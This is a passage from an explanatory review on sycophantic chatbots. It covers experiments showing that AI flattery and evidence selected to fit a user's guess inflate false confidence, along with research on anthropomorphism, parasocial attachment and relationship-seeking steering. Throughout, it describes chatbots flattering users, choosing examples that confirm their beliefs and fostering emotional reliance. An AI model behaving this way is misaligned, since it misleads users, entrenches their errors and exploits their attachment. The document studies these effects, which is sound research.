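$$p(h \mid d) \propto p(d \mid h)\, p(h)$$

Here $p(h)$ is the probability the user assigns to hypothesis $h$, and $p(d \mid h)$ is the probability of the new evidence $d$ if $h$ were true. An impartial source draws its evidence from the world as it is, while a sycophantic chatbot draws it from the world as it would be if the user's guess, $h^*$, were correct. The user doesn't know this and updates as if the chatbot were impartial.

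Suppose people are trying to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers, and have seen 2-4-6. They think the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers going up by two" or "even numbers", and the second is correct. If one in ten possible even-number sequences goes up by two, a sequence such as 8-10-12 is ten times as probable under the narrow rule as under the broad one.

A woman who guesses the narrow rule gets 8-10-12 from the chatbot, and her confidence in the rule rises from 50% to 91%. A second such example raises it to 99%. Nine times out of ten, an impartial source would have shown her a sequence that broke her guessed rule. The example was accurate, since 8-10-12 does fit the true rule, but the chatbot picked it because it fitted her guess.

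Batista and Griffiths prove that if people's guesses reflect their beliefs, the average belief in each hypothesis stays where it started:

$$\mathbb{E}[p(h \mid d)] = p(h)$$

In the example, half the people guess the narrow rule and end up 91% sure of it. The other half guess the broad rule, and the chatbot usually shows them sequences that rule out the narrow one. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 50%, so the group is no closer to the truth, but most of its members have become more certain.

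Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who tried to find the even-numbers rule over three rounds with a chatbot. Only 5.9% of those using an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found it, and their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points out of 100. A version instructed to pick sequences that fitted the participant's guess produced similar results (8.4% and 9.5 points). Of those who saw random even-number sequences, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. The people in that group who didn't find the rule had still learned that their first guess was wrong.

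Another version had instructions to praise participants enthusiastically, but none about which sequences to show. With it, 11.8% found the rule, so praise alone did not make people do worse than they did with the ordinary chatbot. Rathje and colleagues found something similar in politics. When they separated facts from validation, one-sided facts accounted for the change in people's attitudes, and validation accounted for their enjoyment.

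The number game is abstract and has low stakes, and the ordinary chatbot may have chosen examples that fit the participant's guess because it took the guess as a request for such examples. The game also doesn't allow for useful counterarguments like those Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot supplied. The two studies are compatible if one-sided evidence entrenches people mainly when it leaves out everything that would surprise them.

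On this account, flattery works on any user who assumes the chatbot's evidence is impartial. A bond would increase the effect if it made users less suspicious of how the chatbot chooses its evidence, but it would add little if users without a bond already assume impartiality.

### Flattery that people see through

Many people don't notice flattery. For *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 people work with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and asked whether they had noticed any difference. Most could not tell the two apart, and some of those who did notice a difference attributed it to formatting or depth of explanation. Yet many of the same people could describe times outside the study when a chatbot had contradicted itself to keep agreeing.

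Flattery may still work on people who recognise it. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied this in advertising in 2010, before modern chatbots, and the American Marketing Association summarises their work in *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*. They distinguish a person's considered opinion of the flatterer (the explicit attitude) from an immediate, automatic reaction (the implicit attitude). People who spot an ulterior motive lower their considered opinion, but their automatic reaction remains favourable and has more influence on what they do later.

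In one of Chan and Sengupta's studies, 55 students read a leaflet from a fictional department store that blatantly flattered them, according to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where the two researchers worked. The researchers recorded the students' instant and considered responses, and three days later asked them again about the store and whether they intended to buy from it.

Cheng and colleagues' second experiment also found a difference between what people thought of a reply and how much it influenced them. The researchers told half the participants that the reply came from a person and the other half that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the "AI" reply less and rated its quality lower, but flattery changed their view of the conflict about as much in both groups. However, they doubted the source rather than the praise itself. Chan and Sengupta did test transparent praise, but they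 showed that it can make people like a shop, which is a smaller step than making them believe they were right in a quarrel.

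## Attributing a mind to a chatbot, and whether that makes flattery more persuasive

Some people believe that a chatbot has a mind, which nobody believes of a department store's leaflet, and this might give the chatbot's praise more weight. A compliment is only informative if whoever gives it understands what they are praising and means what they say. By this argument, the same flattering answer should have more effect on a user who believes that the chatbot understands and cares than on one who regards it as a text generator. The moderator here would be anthropomorphism instead of attachment.

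The belief could also work the other way, since people know that friends take sides. Theory doesn't settle which effect is larger.

### Why people see minds in machines

People attribute minds to things with very little prompting. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel that showed only moving triangles and circles. Viewers described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape.

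In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of when people anthropomorphise:

- **Elicited agent knowledge.** People know themselves and other people best, so this knowledge comes to mind when they try to make sense of something unfamiliar. The more the thing resembles a person, the more readily they apply it.
- **Effectance motivation.** People want to understand and predict what is around them. Someone whose printer fails at random may decide that it is in a bad mood, which at least offers an explanation.
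- **Sociality motivation.** People want company, and those who lack it are more inclined to find a companion in something that is not human.

Chatbots score highly on all three factors because they write fluently in the first person, their workings are invisible to users, and they answer at any hour. The third factor also makes a selection effect likely, because lonely people may be both more inclined to see a mind in a chatbot and worse off to begin with.

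In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning statements into questions. When a user mentioned her mother, it asked her to say more about her family. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its workings justify.

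The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but lasts through long conversations with a modern chatbot. Freire and colleagues reply that a better program may just produce a stronger ELIZA effect. The persuasiveness of flattery depends on whether the user believes the chatbot has a mind, not on whether it actually has one.

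### Intelligence and feeling

The belief that a chatbot has a mind has at least two parts. Psychologists distinguish agency, which covers abilities such as planning, remembering and reasoning, from experience, which covers feelings such as pleasure, pain and fear. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate from 1 to 100 how capable ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states. The average rating was 59 for states related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, and 12 for states related to experience, such as happiness and guilt. When asked whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences, 43% gave the lowest rating and half gave 6 or less.

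Attributing intelligence to a chatbot could affect flattery differently from attributing feelings to it. A user who thinks the chatbot is intelligent has a reason to treat its praise as a competent judgement, while one who thinks it has feelings may see the praise as sincere but biased. Expert vocabulary, a friendly greeting and a claim to have missed the user are all human-like, but they encourage different beliefs. If a human-like chatbot wins more trust, this may be because it seems more intelligent, not because it seems to care.

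### Social responses without belief

An older line of research suggests that belief may not matter much. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University argued that computers are social actors, meaning that people automatically apply the rules of social life to computers without thinking that they are people. In one experiment, participants worked with a computer tutor and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more favourably than those who used a different one. Afterwards, participants generally denied that they would ever be polite to a machine.

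B. J. Fogg and Nass applied the idea to flattery in *Silicon Sycophants* (1997). They had 41 people play an animal guessing game with a computer and suggest questions to improve the game. One group received praise that they believed assessed their suggestions. A second group received praise too, but the researchers had told them it was unrelated to what they wrote. A third received only neutral messages.

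People in the second group knew the praise was empty. Even so, compared with the third group, they were in a better mood, thought they had done better, enjoyed the interaction more and liked the computer more. Their answers resembled those of people who thought the praise was genuine. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that compliments from a computer can work about as well as compliments from a person.

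The experiment shows that flattery can please people who don't think anyone has judged their work, but it doesn't rule out that flattery has more effect on people who do. With about 14 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate difference between believed and disbelieved praise. It also measured mood, liking and self-assessment, which are easier to change than someone's view of who was at fault in a quarrel.

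Automatic responses also make it hard to tell who believes a chatbot has a mind. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review that found users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge have none. Someone who thanks ChatGPT, or says that it "wants" to help, may therefore not believe it has a mind. But *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that a significant number of users may now mean such remarks literally. If Nass was right about most people, flattery from a more human-like chatbot should work no better on them than flattery from a plain one, because the plain one already triggers the social response.

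### A friendly tone and a human label

The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues tested this prediction by varying the reply's tone separately from its verdict. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound like a close friend while keeping the content. In one scenario, the participant had announced his wife's pregnancy at his brother's home at Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Both versions of the critical reply said he was in the wrong. The machine-like version called his actions "poorly thought out", while the friendly version opened with "Hey there" and ended with reassurance and a heart.

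The table shows how far each group's average differed from that of people who read a machine-like critical reply, calculated from the regression coefficients in the preprint. The ratings use seven-point scales, except for moral trust, which runs from 0 to 7 and covers qualities such as integrity, sincerity and goodwill.

| Reply | In the right | Willing to repair | Moral trust | Would use again |
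|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-like, critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine-like, flattering | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| Friendly, critical | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.41 | +0.23 |
| Friendly, flattering | +2.15 | −1.43 | +0.39 | +0.49 |

Flattery raised participants' sense of being right by 2.07 points in the machine-like tone and by 2.00 in the friendly one. The difference between these effects was −0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.51 to 0.38. A friendly tone is therefore unlikely to add more than about 0.4 points to an effect of 2.

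The result for willingness to repair the relationship is less decisive. The interaction was −0.21 (interval −0.65 to 0.22), where a negative number means that flattery did more damage when the tone was friendly. The difference was not significant, but the data are compatible with a friendly tone increasing the damage by half.

Flattery raised moral trust by 0.61 points when the reply was machine-like but made almost no difference (−0.02) when it was friendly, an interaction of −0.63. This negative interaction is more reassuring, because the friendly tone removed flattery's advantage by making people trust the critic more, not by making them distrust the flatterer. The pattern was similar for using the chatbot again, where flattery's advantage fell from 0.83 points to 0.26.

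This reading depends on how the researchers coded the variables, because reversing the code for tone would reverse the sign. If the machine-like tone is 0 and the friendly tone is 1, the average effect of flattery on moral trust should be 0.61 plus half of −0.63, or about 0.30. The preprint reports 0.29, which confirms the 0/1 coding but not which tone was coded as 0 and which as 1.

The second experiment settles the matter fairly well because it reused only the machine-like replies. Flattery raised moral trust by 0.68 points and willingness to return by 0.96, which is close to 0.61 and 0.83 and far from the −0.02 and 0.26 that the table implies for the friendly tone.

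The two versions of the study differ slightly on these interactions. The *Science* article by Cheng and colleagues gives −0.57 as the estimate for moral trust, whereas the preprint gives that figure for using the chatbot again. The article also reports that only the interaction on moral trust remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so the evidence for an effect on repeat use is weaker. Both estimates are negative, and neither suggests that friendliness makes a flattering chatbot more attractive relative to a candid one.

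A friendly tone doesn't necessarily make people believe a chatbot has a mind, and the experiment didn't ask participants what they thought the chatbot could feel. The second experiment came closer to testing the effect of believing in a mind by attributing half the replies to a person, since people know that a person has a mind, whatever they think of ChatGPT. The human label raised moral trust by 1.09 points but didn't significantly change how flattery affected people's views of the conflict.

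This is probably the best single piece of evidence against the idea that flattery persuades more when people attribute a mind to its source. But the label may have changed more than one belief, since people may also think a human adviser is less objective than a machine. In that experiment, flattery had larger effects on participants who saw the adviser as objective. A human label could therefore make the flattery seem more sincere but less impartial, and the two effects could cancel out.

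### Compliments that arouse suspicion

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, "flattery" meant taking the user's side. Sun and Wang separated agreement from compliments. They had 224 Americans talk with a chatbot about driverless cars, a topic on which people in a pretest had split almost evenly. For half the participants, the chatbot adopted their opinion and supplied arguments for it, while for the other half it kept presenting both sides. Within each half, the chatbot either praised the participant warmly or stayed neutral and professional.

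Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7:

| | Adopted the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. One of the three statements used to score authenticity was that the chatbot was "pretending something just to please its users", so the score is close to a measure of suspected flattery. People apparently suspected flattery when the chatbot both praised and agreed with them, but took agreement without praise as an honest opinion.

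Sun and Wang conclude that a chatbot's agreement reduces trust when it also compliments the user, and increases trust when its manner is neutral. Their evidence is indirect. They found that compliments and agreement interacted in their effect on how authentic people found the chatbot, and then used a mediation analysis to link authenticity to trust. That analysis can't rule out that people called the chatbot authentic because they already trusted it.

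The interaction is also small and only narrowly significant (p = 0.033). Sun and Wang describe the gap between the two complimentary versions as significant, but they report standard errors of about 0.2 for each average, which are too large to clearly distinguish either of the two gaps from zero. The evidence that the gaps differ from each other is stronger than the evidence for either gap alone.

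Other results support the opposite view. The complimentary chatbot gave people a stronger sense of human contact (4.10 compared with 3.56), and those who felt more of it trusted the chatbot more. So human-likeness may raise trust through this sense of contact, while suspicion lowers it. The first effect might be stronger in a setting where praise seemed natural.

Participants' average opinion of driverless cars did not change significantly. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because a chatbot that adopts each participant's opinion would push supporters and sceptics in opposite directions, and the two shifts would cancel out in the average.

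Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, measured persuasion more directly. Their 407 participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover its risks. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but in some conditions it was "warm": it greeted participants, praised their questions and added emojis. In some it also explained the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

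The plain version, with neither warmth nor personal references, was the most persuasive, judging by changes in participants' confidence. Warmth and personal references each reduced persuasion when used alone. Using both made up for the loss but didn't outperform the plain version. In every condition, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat, and the researchers detected no effect of style on these decisions.

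If plain arguments already reverse most decisions, a friendly manner can add little. Emojis may also have seemed out of place in a discussion of flooding. The assistant did not know what participants had decided, so it praised them without taking their side. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether friendliness makes advice persuasive, and only indirectly about flattery. By contrast, a study that Yazan and colleagues cite found that people who saw a chatbot as warm tended to give more to the charity it was promoting.

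### Chatbots that claim feelings

Greetings and emojis make a chatbot seem mildly human-like, and companion chatbots go further when they claim emotions, desires or a body. *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) examined how people react to such claims. A language model wrote 2,240 conversations, playing both the user and the chatbot. The chatbot displayed one of 13 companionship behaviours, including several kinds of validation and claims to have feelings or a relationship with the user. For comparison, other conversations contained no such behaviour, a reminder that the chatbot was an AI, or a dismissive response to the user.

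In the first study, 628 Americans rated the conversations, and in the second, 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria did. Companionship behaviours made the chatbot less likable in both studies and lowered people's confidence in its competence and reliability. In the second study, they also made it seem less human-like.

That last finding challenges an assumption designers and critics often make, that a chatbot will seem more like a person if it claims to have feelings. If such claims instead remind people that a machine is pretending, then human-like design is distinct from anthropomorphism, and an experiment that varies the design may not have changed how strongly people believe the chatbot has a mind.

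The raters, however, were reading conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user. Affectionate messages often look foolish to a third party, even when they delight the person who receives them, so people who use a companion chatbot themselves may react quite differently from the raters.

### Perceived intelligence and taking advice

To study belief directly, Colombatto and colleagues had participants rate ChatGPT's mental capacities and answer 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and it was right only 62% of the time. Participants switched their answers in 58% of the cases where the advice contradicted them.

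Participants who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent followed its advice more often, while those who thought it was more capable of feeling followed it slightly less often. The correlation between seeing ChatGPT as conscious and taking its advice was −0.10, and a Bayesian analysis found strong evidence against a positive relationship.

Yet participants who saw ChatGPT as more conscious reported trusting its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. Reported trust in a chatbot can therefore show the opposite pattern from actual use of its advice. This is a reason for caution about the many studies that measure only reported trust, including Sun and Wang's.

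The quiz involved no flattery, and questions about a country's population have nothing to do with feelings. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's apparent capacity for emotion may matter more when people ask about relationships or mental health. A man asking whether he was unfair to his sister might well prefer an adviser that seems to know what hurt feels like. The study is also correlational, and people who see ChatGPT as conscious may differ from others in ways that affect how they take advice.

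Much earlier research found that human-likeness makes people more trusting. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of chatbots, many from customer service. Customers trusted human-like chatbots more and were more inclined to buy. They also lost less trust after a chatbot made a mistake, and more of them complied with requests for feedback. Colombatto and colleagues mention similar findings for robots that solve arithmetic problems and for driverless cars with a name, a gender and a voice.

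These results are hard to dismiss, but perceived intelligence may explain many of them. One study reviewed by Monteith and colleagues found that human-like language and appearance together make a chatbot seem more competent. A shop's chatbot that speaks naturally probably does handle requests better than one with a menu of buttons. Chatbots such as ChatGPT all speak fluently now, so an added greeting or emoji may give users no further evidence of competence. Any review of shopping studies, whether by Freire and colleagues or others, would also be weak evidence about flattery, because agreeing to give feedback is very different from changing one's mind about a quarrel.

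### What short experiments can rule out

These experiments may have created too little human-likeness to show whether it amplifies flattery. Sun and Wang's participants rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 out of 7 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness, and the neutral one 4.81. The conversations lasted about six minutes on average. Cheng and colleagues varied tone and label only in the experiments where participants read a single reply about an imagined conflict. Participants had no time to form a relationship with the chatbot, and someone who has confided in the same one every night for a year may respond quite differently to its praise.

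This objection is right about attachment. The experiments can't show the effects of a bond, and trials that last for weeks provide better evidence. The objection is weaker for attributing a mind, which doesn't take months. Weizenbaum saw people do this in short conversations with a far cruder program, and participants who thought a person was advising them immediately assumed that their adviser had a mind.

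The objection that the studies against amplification are too superficial also applies to the evidence for it. Most of the customer-service studies that support amplification tested brief encounters with chatbots that differed mainly in style.

Colombatto and colleagues found that participants who often used companion apps such as Replika saw ChatGPT as more conscious than others did, but followed its advice in the quiz less often. This hardly proves that companion users resist flattery, since ChatGPT was not necessarily their companion and the advice was about populations. Still, the finding does not support the idea that people used to seeing a mind in a chatbot will defer to any chatbot.

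The experiments are least informative about the few users who are completely convinced that a chatbot really cares about them. Suppose a friendly tone convinces one participant in 20, and flattery then moves those people by one extra point. The average effect would rise by only 0.05 points, while the margin of error in Cheng and colleagues' estimate was about 0.45. The effect could be serious for those people and still go undetected in every study described here.

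To find it, researchers would have to recruit enough people who are already convinced, then randomly assign them flattering or candid answers. They could also try to change the belief by varying how they introduce the chatbot. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) suggests this is feasible. The experiment would need to measure perceived intelligence, feeling and impartiality separately, since these may have opposing effects.

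A chatbot's human-likeness probably does little to make its flattery more persuasive to most adults in a short exchange, and conspicuous friendliness can make it less persuasive. There is better evidence that people follow a chatbot's advice because they believe it is intelligent or objective. Seeing a mind in the chatbot may still have a small effect on how persuasive its flattery is, and may have a large one among users who are certain that it has feelings for them.

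## Parasocial bonds, attachment and dependence

Bonds take time to form, so the evidence on them comes from people who have used a chatbot for months and from trials lasting several weeks. Much of this research uses "parasocial relationship", "attachment" and "dependence" loosely, although flattery may do harm differently in each case.

### Bonds with figures who can't answer

In 1956 the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the term "parasocial interaction" for the way audiences respond to performers on radio and television. A presenter looks into the camera, talks as if to one person and pauses as if for a reply. Viewers come to feel that they know the presenter, who does not know they exist. One of Horton and Wohl's examples was *Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme whose unnamed host spoke to each listener as if he were her sweetheart. Men wrote to her proposing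 marriage. Researchers now usually use "parasocial interaction" only for the response during a programme, and call the lasting sense of a bond a "parasocial relationship".

Horton and Wohl considered the bond one-sided because the performer neither responded to individual listeners nor cared about them. A chatbot responds to what the user has just said and may remember it next week, so the exchange can develop in a way that a broadcast can't. The bond is still emotionally one-sided if the chatbot feels nothing for the user.

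The host of the radio show *Lonesome Gal* gave every listener the same compliments and couldn't comment on their personal disputes. If a user tells a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister, it can reply that he was right to call her selfish. Research on celebrities may help predict how fond people will become of a chatbot, but it is a poor guide to whether they will believe what it tells them about their own lives.

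### The marks of attachment

Attachment theory began with children. The psychiatrist John Bowlby wanted to explain why they cling to a caregiver, and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth watched how infants in an unfamiliar room reacted when their mother left and came back. Bowlby saw attachment as behaviour that connects a person with someone stronger or smarter, as *Users' Attachment Styles and ChatGPT Interaction* recounts. Psychologists later extended the theory to adults. They look for four marks:

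- **Seeking closeness.** The person tries to stay near the figure. A user might open the app on waking and keep it open all day.
- **Safe haven.** The person turns to the figure when frightened or upset.
- **Secure base.** Knowing that the figure is there gives the person the confidence to go off and do other things.
- **Separation distress.** The person is upset when the figure is unavailable.

Julian De Freitas, who studies AI companions at Harvard Business School, argues that they can meet all four criteria, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*.

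The secure base is probably the hardest attachment function for a chatbot to provide. The chatbot serves as one if the man in the birthday example rehearses an apology with it and then rings his sister, but it is only a safe haven if it soothes him every evening and he never rings her. Flattery makes the second outcome more likely, because he has less reason to ring her if the chatbot tells him he was right.

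Using a chatbot as a safe haven also affects how often it can flatter the user. People go to an attachment figure when they are upset, often because of a quarrel. An attached user is therefore likely to bring more quarrels to the chatbot than someone who uses it just as often for recipes. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a study of Replika users that fits this account. In that study, Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina found that distressed and isolated users could become attached to the chatbot if it gave them emotional support and a sense of security.

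Attachment figures are also hard to replace. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an October 2026 editorial, notes that a technically comparable assistant may not feel like the same companion. By contrast, someone who only finds a chatbot useful should be happy to switch to a better one.

### Dependence and its questionnaires

Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot to regulate one's feelings or make decisions, in a way that harms other parts of life. How often someone uses a chatbot is a weak sign of such dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in coping with emotions. A programmer who needs a chatbot to meet a deadline also depends on it, but for work rather than comfort.

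Questionnaires often blur these differences. Many researchers have adapted smartphone or social media addiction scales, which cover craving, withdrawal and loss of other interests. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that these scales may confuse emotional dependence with reliance on a useful tool. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI. Five of them used an addiction framework even though they examined something closer to attachment.

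One widely used measure of emotional dependence covers both how much people feel they need the chatbot and how distressed they are when separated from it. Attachment theory treats some distress at separation as normal, and a person who misses a friend during a holiday would score above the minimum on the same questions. A higher score is therefore weak evidence of harm unless the person's work, sleep or relationships have also suffered.

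Studies that measured attachment and dependence separately have not always found that the two increased together. In a five-week study by Mohit Chandra and colleagues, described in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, people who talked to a chatbot about emotional matters every day became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. A survey cited in *The User-In-Context Framework* linked attachment both to greater well-being and to a less clear sense of self. A bond can thus have benefits that people would overlook if they warned against "dependence".

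### Whether users are attached or addicted

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review of 12 studies of people's connections with robots and chatbots, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026. The reviewers accept that these connections can be personally meaningful, but conclude that the studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement.

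The best evidence on the other side comes from users' reactions when companies changed or withdrew a chatbot. In February 2023 the makers of Replika disabled its erotic role-play, and users who had treated it as a partner described feeling suddenly rejected. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study in which some users grieved when their AI companion's personality changed. Psychiatric Times (2026) describes similar reactions when an app shuts down or an account disappears.

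Grief shows separation distress, which is only one of the four marks of attachment. People also mourn when a television series ends, and few psychologists would call that attachment. But when GPT-4o was replaced, many users wanted it back even though they had a more capable chatbot in the same app on the same day. Habit or addiction would not predict this, because the new chatbot could also satisfy a craving for conversation. These users seem to have found GPT-4o irreplaceable, as people do an attachment figure.

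Another possible explanation is that some users missed GPT-4o's praise more than they missed a particular companion, since OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less sycophantic. The protests aren't evidence for one explanation over the other, because users lost the bond and the flattery at the same time.

Evidence for addiction is also mostly anecdotal. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes how researchers compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. People wrote that they couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, and had let work or relationships suffer. One described chest pain when not chatting. But some posters were caught up in fantasy role-play, and others in endless loops of questions and answers, rather than in a bond with the chatbot.

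Posts about addiction and protests come from people who think they are addicted or care enough to protest, so they are good evidence that severe cases exist but poor evidence of how common such cases are. The review's conclusion is compatible with the existence of severe cases, because a few intense bonds can easily go undetected in 12 studies. Researchers have also only begun to build suitable measures. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item scale of attachment to AI, developed with 1,259 people, that separately scores emotional closeness, the replacement of human contact, and moral regard for the AI.

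Whether flattery does more harm to people with a bond doesn't depend on what the bond is called. The man could give his chatbot's opinion extra weight, or spend every evening with it, without meeting all of Bowlby's criteria for attachment. The label matters more for treatment, since a clinician would handle an addiction differently from a bereavement.

### Setting the dose of relationship-seeking

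Unlike surveys, trials can show whether a chatbot's behaviour creates a bond or lonely people would form one anyway. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) cites an early example, a month-long study by Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard, as showing that deliberate relationship-building can affect how much people like and trust a computer agent and want to continue using it.

Kirk and colleagues made this sort of test much more precise. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. Inside the model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, which the model transforms in a series of steps called layers. Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. From these, a training procedure found a list of numbers, $v$, called a steering vector. Adding $v$ to the model's internal numbers makes relationship-seeking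 replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. If $h$ stands for the numbers at layer 31, steering replaces them with

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where $\lambda$ sets the dose. At $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves as usual. At $+1$ it is warm and sociable, jokes, and talks about its own feelings and experiences, while at $-1$ it is cold and formal. The trials used these three doses and the two halfway between them.

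Written instructions can also make a chatbot friendly, but a user can override them. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner mid-conversation. Models following written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, whereas the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. Participants in the trials therefore received roughly the level of relationship-seeking that the researchers had assigned.

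The two trials had 3,534 participants. Of these, 2,028 entered the four-week trial, which had sessions of five to ten minutes. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered further questions about a month later. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the dose, the topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

As mentioned earlier, relationship-seeking versions raised separation distress by 6 points in the four-week trial. The table shows how these versions and discussing emotional topics each affected other signs of a bond. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

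| | Relationship-seeking versus avoiding | Emotional versus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in disclosing personal matters | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The first column compares positive doses with negative ones, so the baseline is a chatbot that the researchers had made unusually cold. A comparison with an ordinary chatbot would probably show a smaller difference.

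Reliance here means wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, using its information or acting on its advice. The topic of conversation affected reliance about three times as much as the chatbot's manner did, and the gap between topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Someone who confides in a fairly neutral chatbot every day may come to rely on it more than someone who discusses tax policy with an affectionate one. Flattery would also do the most damage when people act on the chatbot's advice.

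Attachment, liking and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a dose of around $\lambda = 0.5$, while the strongest dose put people off. This fits Anthis and colleagues' finding that readers disliked chatbots that claimed to have feelings. But ordinary chatbots may already be close to the most effective dose. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28, and scores were rising by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

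### Liking less and wanting more

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to repeat it. The two usually go together, but an addicted person may want an experience more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for early signs of this pattern.

In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking chatbot 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because engagement ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking chatbot and risen for the other. Participants also came to feel less understood by the chatbot. Meanwhile, separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster at higher doses.

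This rise is weaker evidence of craving than it may seem. Participants were asked whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over, and most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Attachment theory predicts distress when a separation approaches, whether or not the bond has grown stronger. Participants were also about to lose a job that paid £12 an hour, but this was true for every version, so it can't explain the differences between them.

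The researchers also classified each participant by whether liking and wanting had gone up or down. For 23.0%, wanting had risen while liking had fallen, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency formation. This does not mean that nearly a quarter of people were becoming dependent, because the classification ignores the size of the changes. A slight decline in liking and a slight increase in sadness would be enough.

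Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. When the comparison combined a relationship-seeking chatbot with emotional topics, which is closest to how people use companion apps, one more person showed it for every 11 users.

To check whether attachment affected what people did, Kirk and colleagues told participants at the end that the servers were about to shut down. They could finish immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their AI. Of those who had used it for a month, 44% said goodbye, and they reported far more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 compared with 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among people who had used the chatbot only once. However, the researchers hadn't assigned people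 to the two trials at random.

The effect of the chatbot's manner was less clear. Relationship-seeking versions did not lead significantly more people to say goodbye than relationship-avoiding versions, because the coldest version also drew many goodbyes. Some participants may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity, so it is a noisy sign of attachment.

### No measurable effect on well-being

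After a month, chatbots' relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. The estimate for emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. For social health, which covered loneliness and social contact, it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot, but that benefit shrank over the month.

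Participants who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. The emotional conversations may not have harmed anyone, since the emotional group was no worse off than people who had used the chatbot only once, while the political group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took up time that people could have spent on something more beneficial.

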